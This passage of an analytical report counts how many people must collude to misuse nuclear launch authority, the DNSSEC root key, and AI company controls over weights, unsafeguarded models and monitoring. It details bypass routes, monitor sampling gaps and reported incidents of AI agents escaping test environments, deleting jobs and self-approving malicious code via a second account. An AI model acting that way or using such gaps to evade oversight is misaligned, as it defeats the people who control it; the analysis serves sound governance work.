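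Wellerstein takes the first two seriously but finds the others weaker. Two civilians could share the decision without giving any of it to the military. He also argues that the current arrangement undermines civilian control if it depends on generals to refuse bad orders. Speed is a much better reason for letting one person answer an attack than for letting one person start a nuclear war.

### Requiring a second official

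Several countries appear to require more than one person's agreement to a nuclear launch, though Wellerstein warns that outsiders know little about how their systems work in practice. The table applies the count to his descriptions and to some American proposals, on the assumption that the leader is the usurper, everyone else follows the procedure, and the leader can't replace the people who must agree.

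| Arrangement | Who must agree with the leader | Recruits needed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom | Nobody | 0 |
| China | The head of a second committee, who is the same person | 0 |
| France | The head of the president's military staff | 1 |
| Russia | The defence minister or the chief of the general staff | 1 |
| Israel | The defence minister, or another minister if the prime minister holds that post | 1 |
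| Proposal: one cabinet member agrees | That cabinet member | 1 |
| Proposal: Gronlund, Wright and Fetter | The vice president and the Speaker of the House | 2 |
| Proposal: Stone | A majority of a group of congressional leaders | Up to 8 |

China requires two offices to agree, but one man holds both, which is the flaw that Li and colleagues illustrated with Bob and his purchase order. Israel's rule, according to recent information that Wellerstein cites, avoids this by naming a substitute. France reportedly splits the codes, with the president holding half and the officer holding the other half. Russia has a 2-of-3 rule on paper, but it is unclear whether the two officials could act without the president. If they could, the rule that restrains the president would also let them bypass him.

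The American proposals differ mainly in whose consent the president would need. Jeremy Stone, then president of the Federation of American Scientists, suggested in 1975 that a president should need the assent of a majority of certain congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first. His list has 14 seats, so a majority is eight people if nobody holds two seats. A 2017 bill by Markey and Lieu went further and would have required Congress to declare war and expressly authorize the strike. Wellerstein doubts that Congress would ever agree to this, and suspects that the bills' supporters do too. For them, the requirement would work as a ban on first use.

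Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter proposed a smaller group, the next two people in the line of succession. If the president could not reach them in a reasonable time, he could decide alone. That exception addresses the worry that an enemy might disable the system by killing one of them, but it would also give a president who wanted to act alone a reason to make them hard to reach. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the attorney general confirm that an order was lawful and within the president's authority. Others would give the secretary of defense a veto, which many people think the office already has.

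The president's power to dismiss both officials weakens the last two proposals. Wellerstein noted in a discussion below his 2016 article that the secretary of defense serves at the president's pleasure. A president whose secretary refuses could appoint someone more willing, as Nixon eventually found someone to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor. The president would still need one recruit, but could search among everyone eligible for the job. This is the same problem as an administrator who can edit the list of keyholders, except that here the president is both the administrator and the usurper.

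One reply is to choose people the president can't dismiss, such as the vice president and the Speaker. The Speaker may belong to the opposing party. The vice president is less independent because he or she was usually elected on the president's ticket.

Another reply is that dismissal takes time and attracts attention. A president who fires the defense secretary at midnight and then asks the successor to approve a nuclear strike has warned many people that something is wrong. Splitting the codes would strengthen this reply, since a successor could not help until he had received the secretary's half. (Wellerstein favours building any new check into the technology, though he doesn't discuss this use of it.) The reply is convincing for a president who acts in a rage, but much less so for one who has been planning for a year and appointed a compliant secretary at the start.

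Scholars also disagree about whether Congress could impose any of this. In 2016 Wellerstein thought it might be difficult, because the president's control of the weapons rests on his constitutional role as commander in chief. By 2019 he called the constitutional case for sole authority "flimsy", since the Constitution divides the war powers between the president and Congress and no statute specifies who may order a nuclear strike. The law article *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021) also argues that the constitutional debate so far should not deter Congress from legislating.

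## The count in the DNSSEC root key ceremony

The people who manage the root key of the internet's naming system face much the same problem as the missile designers. No small group should be able to misuse the key, but it must still be usable on schedule when some of the people with access are absent. The key's managers publish the number of people each procedure needs, unlike the US military, so the count here can be more exact than it was for Minuteman.

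The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names like example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. At the top of the system is the root zone, a list of who runs each top-level domain, such as .org or .br. DNSSEC is a set of extensions that adds digital signatures, so that software can check that nobody has altered an answer on its way across the internet. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) describes these signatures as forming a chain of trust that starts at the root. (IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is the body that manages the root zone. PTI, a subsidiary of the non-profit ICANN, does the work.)

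The root zone has two keys. Verisign, the company that publishes the root zone, signs the zone's records with the zone-signing key. The key-signing key, or root key, signs only the list of valid keys, which includes Verisign's. In most zones one organization holds both keys, but in the root zone ICANN operates the root key and Verisign operates the zone-signing key, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.

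Someone who misused the root key could sign their own zone-signing key with it, then use that key to sign false entries. A false entry might name an impostor as the operator of a whole country's domain, and software that checks signatures would accept it. VeriSign's *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008) describes whoever controls the root key as "the final authority over what information is published in the root zone". The forger would still need a way to get the false entries to people's computers.

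### How a ceremony runs

ICANN keeps the key at two sites in the United States, one near each coast. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, staff and outside volunteers usually meet four times a year to sign the keys that Verisign will use for the following three months. The first ceremony took place in Culpeper, Virginia, on 16 June 2010.

A tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module holds the key and signs whatever an authorized group feeds into it. The key never leaves the module in readable form. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), the module sits in one safe and the credentials that activate it sit in another. Both safes are in a cage that people can reach only through the ceremony room.

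A ceremony administrator runs the event, and an internal witness attests that everyone followed the script. Both are on the staff, and they must enter the cage together. One safe controller then opens the equipment safe, and another, who knows a different combination, opens the credentials safe. A system administrator is on hand in case equipment fails.

The credentials safe contains deposit boxes, each belonging to an outside volunteer called a Crypto Officer. A box opens only with two keys, the administrator's and the officer's, and holds a smartcard in a sealed bag. Once three officers have retrieved their cards and inserted them one at a time, the module is ready to sign.

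Before the module signs the request, the people in the room check that Verisign sent it. A Verisign representative they know can read out a short fingerprint of the file, in person or over a loudspeaker phone, or the system can trace the request back to the previous one. This check matters for the count because it makes the officers' cards harder to use for a request they would never have agreed to. After the signing, the participants put the cards and the module into new signed bags with serial numbers and return them to the safes before anyone leaves.

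Cameras record the ceremony. Outside witnesses, who may include auditors, watch and attest to what they saw, and staff review the logs afterwards. The officers are also there to watch and, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, to attest to the wider community about how the ceremony went.

The 2022 procedure calls for at least nine people at a signing: three officers and six staff. Two of the staff are internal witnesses, apparently because nobody may be alone in the ceremony room or the cage. Using the key without authorization would take fewer people than the procedure calls for.

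### Three officers, four employees

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (October 2025) requires 3 of 7 Crypto Officers to activate the module. The officers must come from separate organizations and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. A second group of seven, the Recovery Key Share Holders, must meet the same conditions. Each holds one share of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five of them can rebuild that key.

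Each site has its own seven officers, and nobody may serve at both. If all 14 officers were in one pool, a usurper could choose from 364 possible trios. With two groups of seven, only 70 trios work, 35 at each site. Blocking takes more officers, since five must refuse to stop a signing at their own site, and ten, five at each, to stop the officers at both sites from signing.

The April 2025 edition of ICANN's practice statement, *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS*, requires at least seven trusted people to reach and activate the module. Four are staff (one ceremony administrator, one internal witness and one controller for each of the two safes) and three are officers. Nobody may hold two of these roles, which rules out the method Bob used to authorize payment for his own order.

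Under the written rule, a usurper must recruit seven people, or six if they already hold a role in the ceremony. The backup is better protected. It takes three staff to get at the encrypted copies and five share holders to rebuild the key that decrypts them, for a total of eight people.

Both numbers are for use of the root key, but a usurper might care only about forging entries in the root zone. Verisign's zone-signing key signs those entries directly, and the company acknowledged in 2008 that someone who compromised the key could forge them too. However, the zone-signing key changes more often than the root key and depends on it for legitimacy. ICANN bars anyone with a role in controlling one key from having a role in controlling the other, so a usurper who found it too difficult to get ICANN's seven to collude could try the separate group at Verisign.

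### Drilling the boxes

The officers take their deposit-box keys home but leave their smartcards at the site, because IANA requires each site to store everything needed to activate its module. All the officers' cards have the same PIN, which is printed in the policy, so the PIN doesn't increase the number of people who would have to collude. Each officer therefore contributes only the key to a metal box inside ICANN's own building.

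In an emergency, staff may open that box without the officer. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers what to do if officers are unavailable and the current signatures are about to expire. If there is no time to choose another date and no physical key is available, staff film the event, write attestations and drill the box open. They sign the request and send the result to Verisign. When enough officers can travel, staff hold an extra ceremony and hand out new keys.

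The exception guards against the signatures running out, which would cause software that checks them to stop accepting answers from the root. The officers are also volunteers, and under the 2022 procedure no contract requires them to attend. But the exception also applies when officers refuse to come. Five refusals at each site would block the ordinary procedure, but staff could still sign by drilling. The missile force made a similar choice when it gave an airborne command post the means to launch if the crews refused.

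Drilling removes the three officers from the count and leaves the four staff.

| Route to using the root key | Staff | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activation | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Rebuilding it from the backup | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Drilling the deposit boxes | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The open number is therefore four, or three if the usurper is one of the four. Launching a Minuteman through two capsules also happens to take four officers. Under the Practice Statement, ICANN's management must consent to any departure from the normal controls in a disaster. Following that rule would require a fifth person, unless the usurper is the manager who consents, but the safes can physically be opened without that consent.

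Even a count of four may be too high, because the 2022 procedure also allows a safe to be forced open if its combination has been lost, while the ceremony administrator and an internal witness watch. The attendance list for a forced opening still includes a controller for the safe, but that person might be newly appointed. A usurper who could choose the new controller would have an easier time than one who had to work with the existing controllers, as the count of four assumes.

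The officers matter much more to a usurper who needs secrecy. ICANN splits its four ceremonies a year evenly between the two sites, so the officers at each site visit about every six months. At the next visit, at least three of them would find that somebody had forced the boxes. To avoid this, the usurper could recruit three officers to open their boxes properly, or recruit everyone who attends the next ceremony, again at least three people. Either way, the total is at least seven people, not counting those who review the logs and recordings.

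The designers seem to have had detection in mind, since the sentence in the policy that allows no compromise is about "undetected theft, tampering, or unauthorized use" of the key. Filming also helps with detection, but only if someone outside the plot watches the film. An officer who believes a false story about an emergency would also keep quiet without having joined the plot, which is a weakness of emergency procedures in general.

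A usurper who acted openly would gain less the faster others could stop trusting the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) treats unauthorized use as a compromise, which would start an emergency replacement. ICANN commits to being able to publish an interim key within 48 hours. But millions of computers have the old key built in as their starting point for trust, and their operators would have to install the new one. When a key is lost rather than stolen, ICANN plans to give operators at least 30 days' notice. An orderly replacement takes far longer. IANA published the next root key in January 2025, and it is due to be used for the first time on 11 October 2026, 21 months later.

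If a usurper acted openly, some software could therefore still accept the forgeries for days or weeks. That is worse than a night with borrowed computing power but less permanent than a stolen copy of a model's weights.

The recovery procedure also lets staff make a temporary key outside both sites, without officers or safes, if neither site is accessible. This is a much weaker route for a usurper, because computers elsewhere would not automatically trust a new key that the old one hasn't signed. Thousands of operators who appear nowhere in the ceremony rules would have to choose to install it, though many might do so if the announcement looked genuine.

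### One in a million

Unlike the nuclear manuals described earlier, the Practice Statement includes a numerical target for collusion. ICANN states that if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the required combinations of people keep the probability of finding a group that would collude below one in a million. The 2020 edition has the same target.

Simple arithmetic comes close to reproducing the claim. If a site has the minimum of two people for each of the four staff roles, and each person has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one of a pair is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The chance that all four pairs include a dishonest person is 0.0975⁴, about one in 11,000. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about one in 266. Multiplying these last two chances gives about one in 2.9 million for one site, or about one in 1.5 million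 for at least one of the two sites, which meets the target.

The drilling route doesn't need the officers, so the factor of 266 disappears. The chance that a site has a dishonest person in each of the four staff roles is one in 11,000. If 5% is the right figure, the emergency exception makes a willing group at that site 266 times as likely, and its probability is about 90 times the target.

Spare staff also raise the probability. IANA's 2022 procedure recommends a total of four ceremony administrators and four internal witnesses, and allows them to serve at both sites. If all eight could work at one site, the ordinary route there would have a probability of about one in 800,000, which misses the target even without any drilling.

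I would not put much weight on the exact figures, 

because the 5% is an assumption and real people's honesty isn't independent. The four staff share an employer, and the president of PTI or its security office assigns the ceremony administrator. A usurper in one of those posts would not be drawing four names at random. On the other hand, the calculation only gives the chance that a willing group exists, not the chance that the usurper finds it undetected.

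### The pandemic

According to a timeline from NOG.fi, a site for Finnish network operators, the pandemic kept the volunteer officers from traveling in 2020, and face-to-face ceremonies resumed only in 2022. Preparations for replacing the root key in 2021 stalled. That replacement is now due in October 2026.

On 7 April 2020, IANA revised its recovery procedure, adding a scenario for signing further ahead than usual so that the root could go longer without a ceremony. Under the current policy, ICANN's side and Verisign must both consent, and executives at both must approve. ICANN's side then keeps the extra signatures in secure storage and releases them as Verisign needs them. A thief who took these signatures would gain much less than one who could use the key, because the signatures cover only keys that Verisign had submitted. However, outsiders visit the safes less often under this arrangement,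 so a box that had been forced open could go unnoticed for longer.

The recovery procedure also suggests that officers who can't attend send their deposit-box keys ahead by courier in tamper-evident packaging. Unlike drilling, this leaves the locks intact. But once three keys have arrived, the staff have everything they need, and the count is four while they keep the keys.

### Who chose the outsiders

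ICANN (2010) proposed to recruit the 21 officers and share holders, whom it called Trusted Community Representatives, from volunteers in the internet community. It excluded anyone affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or the US Department of Commerce, which at the time had to authorize changes to the root zone. Today's criteria exclude people from ICANN, PTI and Verisign, but no longer mention the department.

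*They were seven*, a June 2010 blog post from the Internet Governance Project, reports that less than a week before the first ceremony, engineers were arguing about whether ICANN should publish the volunteers' names in advance. Joe Abley of ICANN wanted to withhold the list until the ceremony to reduce the chance that anyone would pressure the volunteers. Roy Arends, one of DNSSEC's main architects, trusted the people he knew on the list and wanted to see the rest.

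Keeping the names secret protects against outsiders, who can't bribe or threaten people they can't identify, but not against a usurper inside ICANN, who already has the list. It also keeps everyone else from noticing if the list includes the usurper's friends. The names came out the day before the ceremony, which left little time to pressure the people on the list or to scrutinize it.

The Internet Governance Project's main complaint was that nobody outside ICANN had vetted the volunteers. Since 3 of 7 officers were enough, it argued, three people whom the wider internet community didn't trust might be able to generate a key and sign with it. Depending on who was chosen, a single state might keep control of the root. Abley replied that ICANN had sought volunteers in all five regions served by the internet's address registries and had required geographic diversity. The post's author thought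 this avoided the problem, because a diverse group can still contain three people who shouldn't be there.

The complaint's count is too pessimistic about the officers, because three of them can't sign anything without the four staff, who control the building and the safes. Kim Davies similarly told Australian network operators in *Trusted Community Representatives* (2010) that neither officers nor share holders can do anything with their piece alone. But the complaint was right to raise the issue of selection, since ICANN had picked the people meant to check on it. PTI's security office maintains the list of officers today. That office resembles the administrator who could edit the list of keyholders, except that the officers' names are now public and anyone can object to them.

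The fear about a single state looks weaker given who the officers are, because no government could find three of its own nationals at one site. In 2010 the East Coast site had two Americans among its seven officers and the West Coast site had one, and no other country had more than one officer at either site. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, the East Coast officers now come from Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka, and the West Coast site has no American officers.

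Both sites are in the United States, and PTI's address is in Los Angeles. If the US government could compel four employees to drill the safe deposit boxes, it would not need the officers' cooperation. The officers' nationalities would not prevent this and would affect only who objected afterwards. The geographic spread protects much better against every other government, which would have to get people into a guarded building in a foreign country.

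Some engineers thought from the start that the volunteers were there largely for reassurance. In *Web expert on his 'catastrophe' key for the internet*, an exchange on a network operators' mailing list, Donelan (2010) wrote that trust depends on perception, "whether justified or not", and that the community had wanted "many ceremonial key holders". "Ceremonial" is a fair description of their power to stop a signing, but it undersells their value as witnesses, since ICANN doesn't employ them and can't order them to keep quiet.

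### Verisign's plan to split the key

In September 2008, Verisign had proposed a different arrangement, an m-of-n rule among the 12 organizations that ran the root servers, the computers that distribute the root zone. It was concerned that any single organization in charge of the root key might fail or be captured by others who wanted control of the root. The 12 organizations had run the servers for years, some for more than 15, and in Verisign's view had no stake in what the zone contained. Verisign offered to store the key for them and handle the equipment. In slides from that November, it described the custodian as keeping the key safe without being able to use it (VeriSign, 2008).

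Only three of the 12 organizations were based outside the United States, so the American organizations could have approved a signature on their own at any threshold up to nine. A threshold of ten would have required at least one foreign organization, but it would also have let any three organizations block a signing. Weighted shares, or a rule that some approvals must come from abroad, could require foreign approval without giving any three organizations that power. ICANN's officers are much more international, but they are individuals, whereas Verisign proposed institutions.

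The plans also differ in what the outsiders hold. With the equipment Verisign described, each organization would have its own plastic key with a chip inside and its own PIN, and the module would not sign until enough of the keys were present. If the organizations took their keys home, a custodian who drilled open every box in the building still couldn't activate the module. The outsiders could then have stopped a signature, which ICANN's officers can't do.

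The same feature would have been awkward in 2020, when borders were closed. The custodian would have needed enough organizations to send their plastic keys and reveal their PINs, unless it had kept some way of signing without them.

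## The count inside an AI company

ICANN publishes the number of people each root key procedure needs, and even the PIN on the officers' cards. AI developers publish much less about who must approve what, partly because they don't want to help thieves. Anthropic has published enough for a partial count of the people needed for one action, getting access to the model weights. The only information on other actions is scattered statements from Anthropic and OpenAI.

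### Access to the weights

In its 2023 call for two-party control, Anthropic described a design in which nobody has lasting access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets access for a limited time. The company thought that even young AI labs without a large firm's resources could manage this. Its October 2024 plans, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), added a hardware device that employees use to prove their identity.

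The rule was in force by May 2025, when Anthropic reported on the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it applies to its more capable models. Any employee who needs the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

This rule requires two people, including the one who asks. A usurper who is entitled to ask needs one recruit. Otherwise they need two, one to ask and one to approve. By comparison, four officers in two capsules can launch a Minuteman, and four employees can drill open ICANN's deposit boxes. Anthropic doesn't specify the second person's rank, describing them as a coworker in the 2023 post and "a second employee" in its Risk Report of February 2026. If any employee can approve, an executive could ask someone several levels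 below, and having more eligible people improves the chance of finding a willing one.

Someone with access to the weights must still copy them out of the company. The weights run to several terabytes, and Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If, for illustration, a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is ten megabytes a second, the transfer takes about 56 hours. Colleagues would have two days to notice and stop it, so the usurper would also need whoever monitors for unusual traffic to stay silent. In 2025 the actual limits did not yet offer this much protection. Anthropic called them preliminary and expected to lower the rate enough to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time".

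The exceptions are mostly secret. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, so some existed. Its February 2026 Risk Report describes ten notable security controls and marks a redaction only for two-party approval. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, counts redacted caveats on six of the same ten controls in the next edition. That edition doesn't identify the six.

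In February, Anthropic gave public safety as its reason for withholding the list of exceptions. That is a fair reason, since the list would show a thief where to start. But secrecy protects only against outsiders. A usurper near the top of the company can presumably learn the exceptions, while outsiders who might have objected to them cannot. ICANN's 2010 decision to withhold its volunteers' names had the same weakness.

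The most important exception for the count may be people who already have access and so need no approval. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide security drive that began in April. The drive reduced the number of accounts, used by people or software, that can reach the weights or customers' data at any time. Some accounts still have this access, whereas the 2023 design would have left no person with it. A usurper with one of these accounts can get in without anyone's approval, and any other usurper needs to recruit only one person who has such an account. The approval rule wouldn't stop them from taking a copy, though the limits on outgoing data might.

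Anthropic's models also run on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Under ASL-3, these companies must have controls equivalent to Anthropic's own, including multi-party code review and protection against insider threats. A complete list of routes to a model would have to include the people at those companies who could access a copy, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many there are.

### The insiders out of scope

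Anthropic classifies insiders by their permissions. A "basic" insider has no access to systems that process model weights. A "sophisticated" insider has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access, regardless of their hacking skill. Of the two, ASL-3 covers only basic insiders.

So, by definition, ASL-3 does not claim to stop anyone who can use the two-party rule. Anthropic claims only that the rule makes an attacker who takes over one person's account less likely to reach the weights. I read it as a rule against intruders that incidentally requires a dishonest employee to recruit one accomplice. That is useful, but nobody seems to have chosen the number two to stop someone trying to seize power.

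Until May 2025 the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's change log. An amended footnote then excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more investment in security than it had yet achieved. The August report still excludes both groups, and according to ai.rud.is, the company's view is that no frontier developer currently meets that standard.

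Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, recommends much more demanding protections for the whole industry once AI can do the work of whole research teams or has dramatically sped up AI progress. Even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should then get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy and controls that bind employees "up to and including the company's CEO". It adds that developers must account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, and for unauthorized changes to models.

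Those two sentences closely describe the kind of usurper this report is about. But they are recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following them on its own. At that stage, it plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for, among other things, concerning behaviour by insiders. If the alerts go to someone outside the plot, this could increase the number of people who must keep quiet, but it wouldn't add anyone whose approval the chief executive needs.

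For the same stage, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". RAND, a research institute, grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of the attackers it should withstand, and SL4 is meant to hold against most ordinary operations by the most capable states. A high grade doesn't by itself determine the effective count, because a company could keep out foreign intelligence services and still let its chief executive obtain a copy of the weights with one subordinate's approval. The grades and the count overlap most in limiting how many people have access, since each person removed leaves one fewer account for a spy to compromise and one fewer potential recruit for a usurper. Google DeepMind's advice also starts with giving access only to people who need it.

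### Models without safeguards, training code and monitoring

The public rules are looser for a usurper who wants to use a model without safeguards. The ASL-3 standard calls for criteria on when to give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, and for substitutes such as vetting, access controls, monitoring and logs, but it doesn't set a number of approvers.

Two cases from 2026 show how many people can end up with reduced safeguards when no approval rule limits the number. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology questions were off for traffic from human feedback vendors, which supply people to rate and correct its models. According to ai.rud.is, about 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, held some 133 million exchanges without the filters. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged.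 Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

In the other case, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. They could access one of those models, Mythos Preview, without its biology filters for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took the weights, and Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip.

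Both cases matter because a company that decides to require three approvals for fully unrestricted models also has to find all the places where people already use them without asking anyone. Neither case involved such a model or a usurper.

A usurper could also work from inside a government agency. Anthropic makes versions of Claude for national security work that refuse fewer requests in that field. Every user needs at least a Secret clearance, and as of February 2026 Anthropic did not monitor how they used the models. Agencies may keep their own logs, but if one doesn't, a usurper there would have no monitors to silence.

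Changes to training and security code have their own rules. In the repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires "additional reviews on some changes", cryptographic signatures on all changes, and a designated team for critical parts. It doesn't say which changes need the extra reviews or how many people carry them out. Claude helps review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. The usurper can't win over an AI reviewer the way they could a person, and it may well refuse a bad change. But if it ever replaced the human reviewer, the usurper would need only the cooperation of whoever controls its instructions, who might be the person asking for the change.

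Human reviewers can be weak too. Anthropic found that its employees' review of commands written by Claude appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Its explanation is that almost all of these reviews turn up nothing malicious, so people stop being careful. Keyholders who have approved a hundred legitimate requests may likewise check the next one less carefully.

Some gaps in monitoring already exist, so a usurper wouldn't have to create them. In February 2026 a fairly small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of the AI system that checks coding agents' work, for example because they handled private user data. Anthropic doesn't say who had to agree to an opt-out. According to ai.rud.is, the August report describes an employee whose AI use nobody was logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive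 resources. That agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs, and the company found out because of the deletion. The company now has controls that would very likely have blocked what the agents did, but its monitoring after the fact still doesn't cover every employee.

The company checks only samples of most of its internal traffic. One monitor read 25% of the important actions of common coding agents but only 0.02% of the least closely watched traffic, and it sampled that traffic inconsistently. If someone's conversations fell into that last category and the system chose its samples at random, the monitor would have about a 2% chance of reading at least one of a hundred exchanges. The company built these monitors to catch misbehaving AI systems, so it's unclear whether they would flag an executive's questions.

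On computing power, none of the eight governance measures in Anthropic's policy sets a limit on how much one person may direct.

### Who approves a release

The approvers identified most clearly by name and rank decide a different question, whether a model's risks are acceptable. Under the Anthropic policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. A chief executive who wanted a false report approved would need to recruit only the Responsible Scaling Officer.

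If the company's argument relies heavily on other developers already posing similar risks, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management, must also give explicit approval, which would require several more people. The clause names nobody to decide whether the argument meets that condition. If the same two executives decide, they can keep the count at one by writing a different argument.

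Secrecy would be harder, because at least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Reports of breaches that concern the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one Board member. The policy itself has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive.

The chief executive and the officer can propose changes to the policy, but the Board must approve them after consulting the Trust. This protects the rule better than letting an administrator quietly edit a list.

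| Action | Company | Approvals published | Rank published | Exceptions published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Anthropic | One besides the requester | No | No, though some exist |
| Sensitive code changes | Anthropic | Additional reviews, number not given | No, only a designated team | No |
| Approving a Risk Report | Anthropic | Two | Yes | Yes, the Board and Trust join in one case |
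| Changing the policy | Anthropic | Two proposers and the Board | Yes | None given |

The developers justify most of these rules as protection against theft, compromised accounts or dangerous models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose approval by several people specifically to prevent a power grab by the company's own leaders. Anthropic comes close to their proposal only in its recommendation about the CEO.

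### Alerts after the summer of 2026

Both companies tightened their controls after AI agents broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic reported three such incidents on 30 July. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that its models escaped from a sealed test environment, now known as the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes new monitoring for training runs and tests in which the company's stronger models use tools. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". OpenAI requires the same monitoring whenever anyone inside the company uses its Astra model with tools.

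Fortune (2026) reported two weeks later that an unresolved alert triggers an automatic pause. If so, a usurper who wants the activity to continue must find someone to clear the alert, whereas if the teams have to stop the activity themselves, the usurper only needs them to do nothing. OpenAI doesn't say how many people can clear an alert, either. One recruit may be enough if any one of the three teams can clear it for the others, but the usurper needs at least three if all the teams must agree.

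Anthropic built a classifier for its tests that detects when a model is trying to escape from a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, so the action stays blocked even if nobody responds. The company also deployed a modified version in its training environments. It was building further controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. That stated aim does not cover employees who do so deliberately.

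These systems monitor what the AI does. They would help against a usurper whose plan needs agents to break through a security boundary, but not against a chief executive who uses a legitimate login to ask for a written plan, because that request doesn't breach any boundary.

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a test in which models with reduced safeguards had internet access. According to ai.rud.is, an agent hid malicious code in a proposed change to a public software project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. An approval system that counts accounts can therefore record two approvals when no person has approved anything. A usurper with capable AI and no human recruits would benefit from this weakness, so each approval has to come from a different, identified person.

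### Outsiders who watch and outsiders who can block

An outsider whose approval the system requires raises the open number, while one who only sees what happens can raise only the secret number.

Most of the outsiders in current arrangements are observers. Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports see them almost unredacted and publish their disagreements, but Anthropic's policy gives them no veto. The company must use a reviewer when a report covers models that have reached its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. It asks for comments within 30 days, and a review may arrive after the decision. But the reviewers are fairly independent, because they cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and, since April 2026, the Trust has had to approve the company's choice of reviewer.

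A staff member of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. Anthropic also planned to work with METR on an independent review of the summer incidents. An evaluator working inside a company could notice a great deal, and employees could talk to someone whose job doesn't depend on the chief executive. But finding a weakness or a plot doesn't give the evaluator a way to stop a request.

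Outside testers can create another route to a model without safeguards. Anthropic gives security evaluators and some early partners versions with reduced safeguards, because testers can't measure a model's hacking ability if it refuses hacking tasks. After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organization that tests unreleased models in this way to commit to isolated environments, continuous monitoring and written limits for each test. A count of the routes to a model without safeguards should include the people who control it at these organizations.

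Governments could have stronger powers, but current proposals are mostly about releases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a proposed American framework would require CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, so an understaffed CAISI would barely slow the developer down.

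Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something stronger in June 2026. The Decoder reports that he wants mandatory tests by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft. An official with that power would be a real keyholder for a public release, but a usurper may never want to release the model. The most useful model for a coup would be one that only a few people inside the company know about, and an inspection before release wouldn't cover it unless the law also applied to internal use.

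The Trust is an exception among these bodies because its approval is sometimes required, but that approval covers the Risk Report, not each person's request to use a model.

### A worked example

The company in this example and its numbers are invented. For safety research, the company keeps a model without safeguards. Three of seven keyholders must approve any use of it. The chief executive holds one key and wants to use the model to plan a seizure of power.

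There are three routes.

- **Ordinary approval.** The executive has one approval and needs two more keyholders.
- **Changing the approval system.** One administrator can make a change that grants access, and one reviewer must accept it. The executive needs both.
- **Emergency override.** Two officers can sign for immediate access when the keyholders are out of reach. The executive appointed one of them, who follows his instructions.

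The difficulty is how to count the appointee. If the executive still has to win him over, the override takes two people. If he is already on the executive's side, the formula excludes him and the override takes one person.

| Route | Appointee still to be won | Appointee already won |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 2 | 2 |
| Changing the approval system | 2 | 2 |
| Emergency override | 2 | 1 |
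| **Effective count** | **2** | **1** |

The better number depends on whether the executive takes a risk by asking the appointee to sign. An appointee who might refuse and tell the Board counts as another person the executive has to recruit, but if he signs whatever the executive gives him, the company should treat his signature as the executive's own. An outsider usually can't tell which is true, and people who follow ordinary instructions may still refuse to join a coup. A careful analyst would therefore publish both numbers and name the person who accounts for the difference. I would use the lower number to design the rule, since the company gains little by assuming that an appointee who has never refused would do so in a coup.

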